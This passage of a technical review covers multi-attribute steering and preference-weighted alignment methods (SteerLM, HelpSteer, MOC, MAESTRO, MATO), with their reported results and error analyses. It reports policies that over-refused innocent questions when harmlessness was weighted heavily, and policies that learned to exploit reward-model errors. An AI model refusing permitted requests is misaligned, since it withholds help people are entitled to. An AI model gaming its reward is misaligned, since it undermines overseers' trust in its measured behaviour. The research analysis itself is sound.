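### How much control the settings give

SteerLM's main selling point is control, but the published tests of it are small. For toxicity, Dong and colleagues took the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. They changed only the toxicity setting and measured the answers with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1:

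| Toxicity setting | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.066. Measured toxicity rose at every step, so the setting had some effect, but the maximum setting still produced an average near the bottom of the classifier's scale. The two scales needn't match exactly. Still, a user who asked for 9 out of 9 would expect more than this. Part of the reason may be that toxic answers with high quality ratings are rare in the training data, so a request for both gives the model few examples to draw on. (Dong and colleagues suggest using such settings for game characters and safety testing, and withholding them from users without an acceptable reason.)

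The humour test used just two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humour 9 but said it didn't know any at 6 or below. The other prompt asked for a good way to spend a day. The model listed activities at low settings, at 6 it added a cheeky remark about brushing your teeth, and at 9 it replied "By spending it with you, of course!" The setting clearly changed the answers, and it seems to have made some of them less helpful, since a user who asked for a joke at 6 or below didn't get one.

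Wang and colleagues tested the two style attributes in HelpSteer. Raising the verbosity setting increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity setting increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1, although the scale is supposed to run from language a child can follow to a specialist's language.

They also retrained the model with one attribute left out at a time. Each row gives the results without one attribute, and the last four columns are automatic measures of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Lower perplexity indicates more coherent text.

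| Attribute left out | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading grade | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

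Leaving out any attribute lowered the MT Bench score by at least 0.37, so all five seem to help. On RewardBench, by contrast, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone did as well as one trained on all five.

Wang and colleagues also note that leaving out an attribute worsened the corresponding measure, and conclude that the model uses each attribute effectively. The table supports this conclusion for style, since reading level fell most without complexity and length fell most without verbosity. It doesn't support it for quality, since leaving out correctness lowered TruthfulQA by less than leaving out coherence, complexity or verbosity did. Similarly, leaving out coherence raised perplexity by less than leaving out helpfulness, correctness or verbosity did. The model may use the quality labels almost interchangeably, which would be unsurprising given how strongly they correlate in the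 training data.

### Measuring side effects

A good test of control should check whether attributes the user didn't ask to change stay the same. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for models that rewrite text. It represents each text as a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable qualities such as reading difficulty, formality and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. If the original text is at $z_0$, the user's goal at $z^*$ and the model's rewrite at $\hat z$, the steering error is the distance $\|z^* - \hat z\|$. The paper splits this error into a part along the direction the user requested, called miscalibration, and a part perpendicular to it, which captures side effects.

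For example, a user wants a text's reading difficulty to rise from 0.2 to 0.6 while its formality stays at 0.5. The model raises difficulty to 0.5 and formality to 0.8. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2}$, or 0.32. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change of 0.4, or 0.25. The side-effect score is the unwanted 0.3 change in formality divided by the total distance moved, 0.42, which gives 0.71.

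Chang and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They gave ordinary instructions, such as a request to make a text slightly more formal, to models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.718. Its median steering error rose from 0.404 when it was asked for harder and more formal text to 0.535 when it was asked for harder but less formal text, which goes against the usual pattern. More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but did little to reduce side effects. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

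Chang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using the negative of the steering error as the reward. Unlike SteerLM's loss, this reward directly trains the model to reach a requested level. When only difficulty and formality were controlled, the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for picking the best of 128 answers from the original model. The side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the original model's score was lower partly because it copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases.

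Training also closed the gap in side effects between requests that follow the usual pattern and those that go against it, mainly because side effects on the usual requests grew from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on the unusual requests barely changed, falling from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues nonetheless take the closed gap as a sign that the model learned to control the two qualities independently.

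Nobody appears to have tested SteerLM this way. Its attributes would be a hard test, since asking for an answer that is correct but unhelpful, or complex but short, goes against patterns in the ratings.

### Attribute conditioning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use attribute values, including HelpSteer's, to control models, but most recent work changes the model's internal activations as it generates text instead of fine-tuning it on labelled answers.

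The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, Pre-Control, trains a small network $V$ to predict an answer's final attribute scores from the language model's hidden state $h_t$ partway through the answer. At each token, it adjusts the hidden state to bring the predictions closer to the request:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{h_t} \sum_i w_i\,\big(V_i(h_t) - \tau_i\big)^2$$

If the predictions for two attributes are both 0.6 and the user asked for 0.8 and 0.5, the adjustment raises the first and lowers the second. The constant $\alpha$ sets the step size. Zhang and colleagues report that, with two small models, Pre-Control reached the exact requested scores more often than the methods they compared it with, including writing the desired values in the prompt.

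The network learns from ArmoRM's scores, so the method depends on how well those scores reflect the attributes. If ArmoRM overrates the correctness of fluent but wrong answers, Pre-Control could reach the requested correctness score with such an answer.

*ORBIT* (2026) steers models by rotating their internal activations, which requires no training. The goal of its HelpSteer experiment was to increase helpfulness and coherence while reducing verbosity. Because the experiment set a direction for each attribute rather than a target level, it is closer to maximising a weighted sum than to requesting a specific value such as verbosity 2.

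*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares a steering coefficient with numbers written in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". The coefficient ranges from −10 to 10 and changes how strongly an attribute shapes the text. An AI judge rated the results on a seven-point scale, and the ratings changed more with the coefficient than with the prompted numbers on at least 29 of 35 dimensions. A larger change isn't necessarily more accurate, because it can overshoot the intended level. The comparison also isn't evidence against SteerLM, whose models are trained to interpret the numbers.

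Even NVIDIA seems to use the original recipe less now. In 2024 the company still included SteerLM in NeMo-Aligner, its toolkit for this kind of training, and used it to write some of the HelpSteer2 answers with randomly chosen attribute values, which made their styles more varied. Its reports on the 2025 and 2026 Nemotron models focus on reinforcement learning instead. NVIDIA may still use attribute conditioning to produce varied training data, but no longer presents it as a main way to align its models. Other researchers have moved from conditioning on attribute values to conditioning on preference weights, so that one policy can serve many preference mixtures.

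## Whether the models work for new preference mixtures

Anyone can change the weights in an attribute-based reward model with a line of arithmetic. That doesn't guarantee that the new total is accurate, that a policy will follow it, or that the person who chose the weights will like the answers. Success with one kind of novelty also doesn't imply success with another:

| What is new | Example | What has to hold |
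|---|---|---|
| The weights | Correctness counts for 90% instead of 50% | The correctness score is accurate enough to carry the extra weight |
| The combination of attributes | An accurate answer to the wrong question | The heads can separate attributes that usually move together |
| The kind of prompt | Code, for a model trained on chat | The heads still measure the same qualities |
| The attribute | Condescension | Something other than the existing heads can measure it |
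| The person | A reader whose tastes no annotator shared | The attributes mean the same to that reader, and some set of weights fits their choices |

### How the error depends on the weights

Suppose head $k$ gives an answer the score $r_k + e_k$, where $r_k$ is the rating people would give and $e_k$ is the head's error. The error in the weighted sum is then $\sum_k w_k e_k$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the heads' errors, the variance of the total error is

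$$w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

For two attributes, this equals $w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the errors and $\rho$ is their correlation. As an example, take errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for brevity, and no correlation between them:

| Weight on correctness | Weight on brevity | Standard deviation of the total error |
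|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The total score is least reliable for the user who cares most about correctness. The numbers are invented, but the RM-Bench results suggest that correctness is hard to predict, at least in mathematics and code.

How much an error matters depends on how far apart the answers really are. Wang and colleagues published enough statistics on HelpSteer2 to work out the real spread for any mix of helpfulness and correctness. Suppose each head's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to the other head's error and to the true ratings:

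| Total | Real spread | Spread of errors | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness plus correctness | 2.50 | 0.71 | 93% |
| Correctness minus helpfulness | 0.43 | 0.71 | 27% |

The same helpfulness and correctness heads can be reliable for one purpose and poor for another. Few people would want to score responses by exactly the difference between the two heads, but anyone who moves weight from helpfulness to correctness relies on that difference. If the heads make the same errors, these partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. However, heads that are near-copies of each other would also miss real differences between helpfulness and correctness.

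Errors can be systematic as well as random. For example, if a harmlessness score overrates refusals by one point, the error adds 0.1 to a refusal's total when harmlessness has a weight of 0.1, and 0.9 when the weight is 0.9. Training pushes a policy toward responses with high totals, so the weights also affect which errors it learns to exploit. High accuracy on RewardBench at one set of weights is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at another.

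### Rare combinations and unfamiliar prompts

Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, so few answers can have very different ratings on the two. Together with the means and standard deviations, this correlation implies that the squared gap between an answer's two ratings averages 0.19. A two-point gap has a square of 4, so at most 0.19/4, or 4.8%, of the answers can have a gap that large. That is about 1,000 of the 21,362 answers, and the real number is probably much lower because one-point gaps also contribute to the average.

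A reward model head can have a low average error and still give a very inaccurate score to a response that is factually correct but answers the wrong question. A policy trained mostly for correctness may learn to write such responses.

HelpSteer2 also provides some evidence about unfamiliar prompts. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that weren't in English and, because the annotators weren't programmers, prompts with snippets of popular programming languages. Their 70-billion-parameter model still scored 90.7 in RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. The same base model scored only 54.9 after training on the original HelpSteer, whose prompts were business tasks such as summarising a supplied document.

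A model can therefore apply what it learns from attribute ratings to new kinds of prompt, but this depends heavily on the data. The 90.7 score also applies to one set of weights, which the researchers chose using RewardBench. NVIDIA's larger model did much worse on the code comparisons in RM-Bench.

### Ways to serve many mixtures

Best-of-n sampling can use new weights immediately, because it only has to rank the answers again. A trained policy is harder to change. The obvious approach, multi-objective RLHF, trains a separate policy for every mixture. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used 102 GPU hours to train policies for 11 mixtures of two attributes with a 7-billion-parameter model. Five attributes with weights in steps of 0.1 would give 1,001 mixtures.

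Rewarded soups reduce this to one policy per attribute. Each policy starts from the same model and learns to maximise a single attribute score. To serve a user with weights $w$, the method averages the policies' parameters $\theta_k$:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k$$

Training covers only the extremes, where one attribute has all the weight. The method relies on parameter averaging to produce a suitable compromise in behaviour, but this is far from guaranteed in a network with billions of parameters.

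A variant called Bone Soups trains its policies on skewed mixtures, such as 0.7 and 0.3, instead of on the extremes. If it solves for the coefficients that produce the requested mixture, a request for 0.6 and 0.4 would take 0.75 of one policy and 0.25 of the other. A request for 0.9 and 0.1 would take 1.5 of one and −0.5 of the other, because it lies outside the range of the trained mixtures. Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soups worked well when trained at 0.7 but collapsed at 0.6, the value its developers had recommended. One possible reason is that, with training at 0.6, the request for 0.9 and 0.1 would take coefficients of 2.5 and −1.5, which is a much longer extrapolation.

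Multi-objective decoding (MOD) leaves the parameters alone and mixes the policies' predictions for the next token. It rests on the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If $\pi_k(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_k/\lambda}$ for each attribute, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\sum_k w_k r_k/\lambda}$$

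The right-hand side is the ideal policy for the weighted sum. For example, if there are only two possible next tokens and two policies give the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, combining them with equal weights gives that token a probability of 0.71. The formula is exact for whole answers, but MOD applies it one token at a time, which is an approximation. MOD also has to run every policy for every token.

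Other methods train one policy that takes the user's preferences as input. Rewards-in-Context, like SteerLM, fine-tunes a model on answers labelled with their scores. It converts a user's weights into target scores and puts those in the prompt, so the developer has to know the range of each score. Directional Preference Alignment also trains a single model and puts preferences in the prompt, according to *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025). As its name suggests, the method treats a preference as a direction in the space of attribute scores. Both methods need retraining to add an attribute.

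A policy trained with reinforcement learning can also take the weights as input. Panacea builds them into small added layers of the network, while other methods write them in the prompt. In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) leave the policy unchanged and give the weights to a reward model that scores each possible next token. They use a reward model with 7 billion parameters to steer a policy with 65 billion. They draw the training weights from the whole range of possible mixtures, so any mixture a user requests lies within that range. They report an 18.5% increase in hypervolume on a safety task. Existing reward models supplied the training labels, and hypervolume is an automatic measure, so the increase doesn't show that users would prefer the answers.

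Li and colleagues (not the ENCORE team) argue that no single model can be best for every mixture. Their system, HoE, therefore combines small modules specialised for particular mixtures. With modules for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), it would combine the first two in proportions of 0.4 and 0.6 for a user who wants a (0.7, 0.3) mixture. HoE still interpolates, but over a shorter distance than rewarded soups. The team tested 200 mixtures across 14 attributes, mostly using reward models to judge the results and sometimes using GPT-4 to compare HoE with the original model. HoE did better than rewarded soups and MOD throughout the two-attribute tests.

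By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that one policy with the weights in its prompt matched or beat separately trained policies. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because each separate policy was trained on exactly the total used to judge it, so with enough training a shared policy shouldn't beat it. Probably either the separate policies were not fully trained or the KL penalty restricted them more than the shared one.

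### MOC and its test on unseen weights

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, tested a policy directly on weights it hadn't been trained on. (They are not the team behind SAW.) Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), writes the weights $p$ at the start of the prompt and trains the policy to maximise

$$c_1 \sum_k p_k J_k \;-\; c_2 \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\bar R, p) - \phi\big)$$

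Here $J_k$ is the usual PPO objective for attribute $k$, $\bar R$ is the list of average attribute scores after rescaling, and MSE is the mean squared difference between those scores and the weights. The penalty applies when this difference exceeds $\phi$, which the researchers set to 0.1. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ add up to 1, and MOC recalculates them during training.

The penalty treats each weight as a target level. After rescaling, an average answer scores 1 on every attribute. Suppose a user chooses 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for humour, and the policy's answers are average on both. The penalty then pulls helpfulness down with a strength of 0.2 and humour with a strength of 0.8. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 0.5, the net push is +0.3 on helpfulness and −0.3 on humour. An ordinary weighted sum would still push humour up slightly. MOC can therefore make answers less funny even when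 humour doesn't reduce helpfulness, which may not be what a user who chose 0.2 wanted.

A toy problem shows the advantage of targets. An agent can spend its time fishing or gathering wood, and the best policies collect 100 items in total. If wood has a weight of 0.6 and fish 0.4, a weighted sum is highest when the agent gathers only wood. A user who asked for 60% wood may have wanted some fish. MOC's policies came close to the requested proportions, while policies trained on weighted sums mostly collected one thing. (The Pareto front here is a straight line, a borderline case of the convex-hull limit.)

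For the language-model test, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 11 mixtures of two attributes, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They then drew four groups of random weights in steps of 0.01 and compared MOC with Rewards-in-Context (RiC). Besides hypervolume, they measured Kendall's tau, which shows whether the results come in the same order as the weights. If $N_c$ pairs of mixtures are in the right order and $N_d$ in the wrong one, then for $n$ mixtures

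$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

| Attributes | Group | Hypervolume, MOC | Hypervolume, RiC | Tau, MOC | Tau, RiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 1 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 2 | 19.7 | 16.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 3 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 1 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
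| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 2 | 14.1 | 10.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 3 | 13.3 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 4 | 15.6 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

MOC put every group in the right order. The tau values are consistent with groups of five mixtures, in which case 0.8 means that one pair out of ten was in the wrong order. Tau measures only order, so a policy can score 1 even if it changed much less than it should have. MOC also beat RiC on hypervolume. We can't tell whether MOC did worse with new weights than with the weights it was trained on, because we have no comparable hypervolume for the trained weights. He and colleagues warn against comparing these hypervolumes with those in their main results.

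It was also an easy test of generalisation, because nearly every random weight was within 0.05 of a trained one, and some may have matched one exactly. He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only interpolation. They argue that extrapolation can't arise, because valid weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the training set includes both extremes.

That is true under MOC's definition, but useful weights can fall outside it. For example, NVIDIA gave verbosity a weight of −0.40 in its 70-billion-parameter reward model. A MOC user who wanted to penalise length this way would need a policy trained with brevity as an attribute.

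The reward models that supplied the training signal also judged the results. He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

### Which mixtures to train on

A policy that takes weights as input can't be trained equally on every mixture. Lee and colleagues show that the best choice of training mixtures depends on the attributes. They drew weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates weights that add up to 1 and has one parameter per attribute. High values produce weights close to equal, while values below 1 produce weights near the extremes. Parameters of (5, 5) were the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

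Training for the best average score can also make the policy worse for a minority of users. Suppose a change to the policy raises the score by 1 for 90% of users' preference mixtures and lowers it by 1 for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so training favours the change.

MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, adjusts the Dirichlet parameters $\alpha$ throughout training in order to find the mixtures with the lowest scores:

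$$\max_\theta \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\,w^\top J(\pi_\theta)\,\big], \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}$$

Here $J(\pi_\theta)$ is the list of the policy's average attribute scores when $w$ is in its prompt. The term $g_i$ estimates how the average total would change if $\alpha_i$ rose, and $\eta$ sets the step size. If raising $\alpha_i$ would give the policy easier mixtures, the update lowers $\alpha_i$. PPO then trains the policy on mixtures from the new distribution. The prompt describes each attribute and states the weights in words, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

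Some mixtures may score low because no policy could do well on them, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the policy needs more practice. MAESTRO reduces this problem by comparing scores by rank within each batch when it updates $\alpha$, but it doesn't measure how far the policy falls short of the best achievable result.

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The table shows averages over five runs. "Worst" is a method's lowest weighted score across the 11 mixtures.

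| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Worst | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |

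(The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.) MAESTRO did best on every measure here, and its lead was especially large for the worst-served mixture. In a test on summaries, however, Bone Soups did better on its worst mixture than MAESTRO did on its own. The two attributes in that test, summary quality and faithfulness to the source, hardly conflict, so there was little trade-off to learn. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries whatever the weights.

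MAESTRO's training distribution covers the whole range of mixtures, so it includes every mixture tested. As in the MOC study, the main results are scores from the reward models used in training.

### Scoring the answers with other reward models

Lee and colleagues also had a different set of reward models score the harmlessness and helpfulness of the answers each method had already written. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context had learned to reproduce the scores of particular reward models instead of the qualities those scores should measure. Good results across many mixtures can therefore depend on which reward model scores the answers.

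The new scores also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness model. On HH-RLHF prompts, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original model rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalised them. The fault affected every method. It did the most damage at the mixtures that relied most on the harmlessness score, as the error formula predicts, so results at equal weights would have largely hidden it.

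BeaverTails was a fairer test because refusing is often the right response to its prompts. But the new judge was also a learned model, so it might share some of the old one's mistakes.

### Attributes that were not in training

Changing the weights can't add a quality that no head measures. A new head needs new ratings, but a policy that is given its instructions in words might not need them. Lee and colleagues prompted a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness for humour and helpfulness instead, and prompted a policy trained on humour and helpfulness for harmlessness and helpfulness. As the weights changed, the results covered a range four to five times as wide as those of the original model with the same prompts.

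This is encouraging, but both pairs include helpfulness, so only one attribute in each pair was new. The humour test also rewards short, casual replies, while the helpfulness instruction specifies thorough, detailed ones. A policy that has learned to write less when helpfulness has a low weight could therefore score better on humour without being funnier.

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, use no trained reward models at all to generate answers. The user describes each attribute in words, such as "use concise language", and the method measures how much this instruction $c_k$ changes the probability of each token:

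$$\hat R_k(y_i) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, c_k)}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the token scores $0.69\beta$. While writing an answer, MATO adds up these scores and gives more weight to attributes that have done badly so far:

$$w_k \;\propto\; w_k^{\text{init}}\, e^{-\hat R_k/\tau}$$

For instance, when $\tau$ is 2, two attributes with equal starting weights and running totals of 2 and 0 get new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. This helps stop the answer from neglecting one of the requests. But unless $\tau$ is large, the user's weights are only a starting point.

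Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions, each with four preferences drawn at random from a list of 107. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference, and an answer passed if it scored at least 3 on all four.

| Method | Pass rate, Qwen3-8B | Pass rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences stated | 43% | 34% |
| Preferences in the prompt | 70% | 66% |
| MATO | 75% | 73% |

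Most of the gain came from stating the preferences. All four preferences had equal weights, so this test shows that MATO can handle many different attributes but not that it can balance them as a user asks. The researchers varied the weights only for humour and helpfulness, in steps of 0.2, and used two existing reward models as judges. MATO isn't trained on mixtures, so every mixture was new to it. But its scores depend on how the language model interprets each instruction, so if the model associates "explain for a beginner" with exclamation marks, MATO will reward them.

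### What comparisons reveal about the attributes

Many datasets contain only overall choices between answers. These choices may not determine what the hidden attributes behind them are, which is a problem for methods that learn several attributes from the choices and let users change their weights.

Suppose annotators give two attributes equal weights of 0.5. One reward model gives an answer scores of 3 and 1, and another gives it 1 and 3. Both totals are 2, so comparisons made with those weights can't distinguish the models. If a user changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, the totals become 2.8 and 1.2. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by collecting comparisons under slightly different weights each time. In simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and running, its method came closer than the alternatives to an agent that knew the true rewards.

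Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, work out which new weights are safe when people can also say that two options are incomparable because each is better in some way. In their model, choices depend on the sum of the differences between two options across all attributes, and "incomparable" responses depend on how unequal those differences are. Even with unlimited responses, we can learn only these two quantities. If there are two attributes, we can recover both but can't tell which is which, and if there are three or more, infinitely many sets of attributes fit the same data.

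To see what this does to a user's request, let $w$ be the weights the user sets on the $d$ learned attributes. They have the same effect as these weights on the true attributes:

$$\tilde w = \frac{\mathbf 1}{d} + c\,U^\top\!\Big(w - \frac{\mathbf 1}{d}\Big)$$

The vector $\mathbf 1/d$ stands for equal weights. The matrix $U$ is an unknown rotation or reflection that leaves equal weights unchanged, and $c$ is an unknown scale, which a developer can keep at or below 1. With three attributes and $c = 1$, one possible $U$ turns each weight $w_k$ into $\frac{2}{3} - w_k$:

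| Weights the user sets | Weights that take effect |
|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.37, 0.47 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.23, 0.62, 0.62 |

Equal weights are always safe. In the second row, the policy is still on the true Pareto front but reverses the user's priorities. In the third row, it works against the attribute the user cares about most.

Drago and colleagues prove that the best policy for the learned total stays on the true Pareto front as long as the weights are within a distance of $1/\sqrt{d(d-1)}$ from equal weights. If one attribute gets extra weight and the others share the rest equally, its weight must stay below $2/d$, which is 0.67 for three attributes and 0.40 for five. With three attributes, a weaker guarantee holds beyond the limit: no other policy can improve every attribute by more than a quarter of the largest attribute's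 range. With more than three, the theorem gives no guarantee beyond the limit.

This result doesn't apply to HelpSteer's attributes, because annotators rated each one separately, so we know which score belongs to which quality. This is a strong reason to collect such ratings, even though they add little to accuracy on RewardBench. The result also assumes that people respond as the model describes and that we have learned their response probabilities exactly. With real data, even weights inside the safe region could give worse results.

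### People whose preferences nobody sampled

A new user may weigh the attributes differently from the annotators or disagree with their ratings. New weights can serve someone who agrees with the annotators about which answers are clear and which are correct but cares more about clarity. Reweighting the existing scores won't reliably help someone who is confused by an answer the annotators rated 4 for coherence, because the coherence head predicts the annotators' ratings.

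This second problem could be common with HelpSteer2, because its filtered ratings are close to a consensus of American annotators. A head trained on them might predict the average annotator's ratings very accurately and still be wrong for a user in another country.

Even when a new mixture differs only in its weights, someone has to determine those weights. Luo and colleagues assume that users state their preferences and weights explicitly, but a number such as "80% harmless" has no fixed meaning. In a weighted sum, its effect depends on how much the harmlessness scores vary, while in MOC it is partly a target level. Two systems could therefore follow the same request correctly and write quite different answers.

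A personalised reward model can avoid asking for numbers by fitting the weights to the user's own choices, but it needs a lot of choices. Suppose a user sees 20 pairs, and in each pair one answer is a point more correct and the other a point briefer. For a user who is close to indifferent, the standard error on the difference between the two weights is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.45$$

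After 20 choices, the system could barely distinguish someone who chooses the more correct answer 71% of the time, a difference of two standard errors, from someone with no preference. With five attributes, it would have to estimate several such trade-offs from the same number of choices. The system could start from the average user's weights and adjust them gradually, which would reduce the error for typical users but leave unusual users with the wrong weights for longer.

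The estimated weights may also apply only to the kinds of prompt on which the user made the choices.

Simulated users avoid most of these difficulties. In LEMUR, each simulated teacher has a fixed set of weights, so a weighted sum describes that teacher's preferences exactly. Adikari and colleagues train a separate reward model for each teacher, then produce a range of policies from which each teacher can choose. This preserves disagreements between teachers instead of averaging them, but it doesn't test whether real people's preferences are as stable or as simple. In the MATO experiment, each user consists of four preferences drawn at random, and GPT-4o decides whether an answer meets them. Real preferences probably come in more coherent groups, and a real user might reject an answer that meets all four preferences for a reason not on the list.
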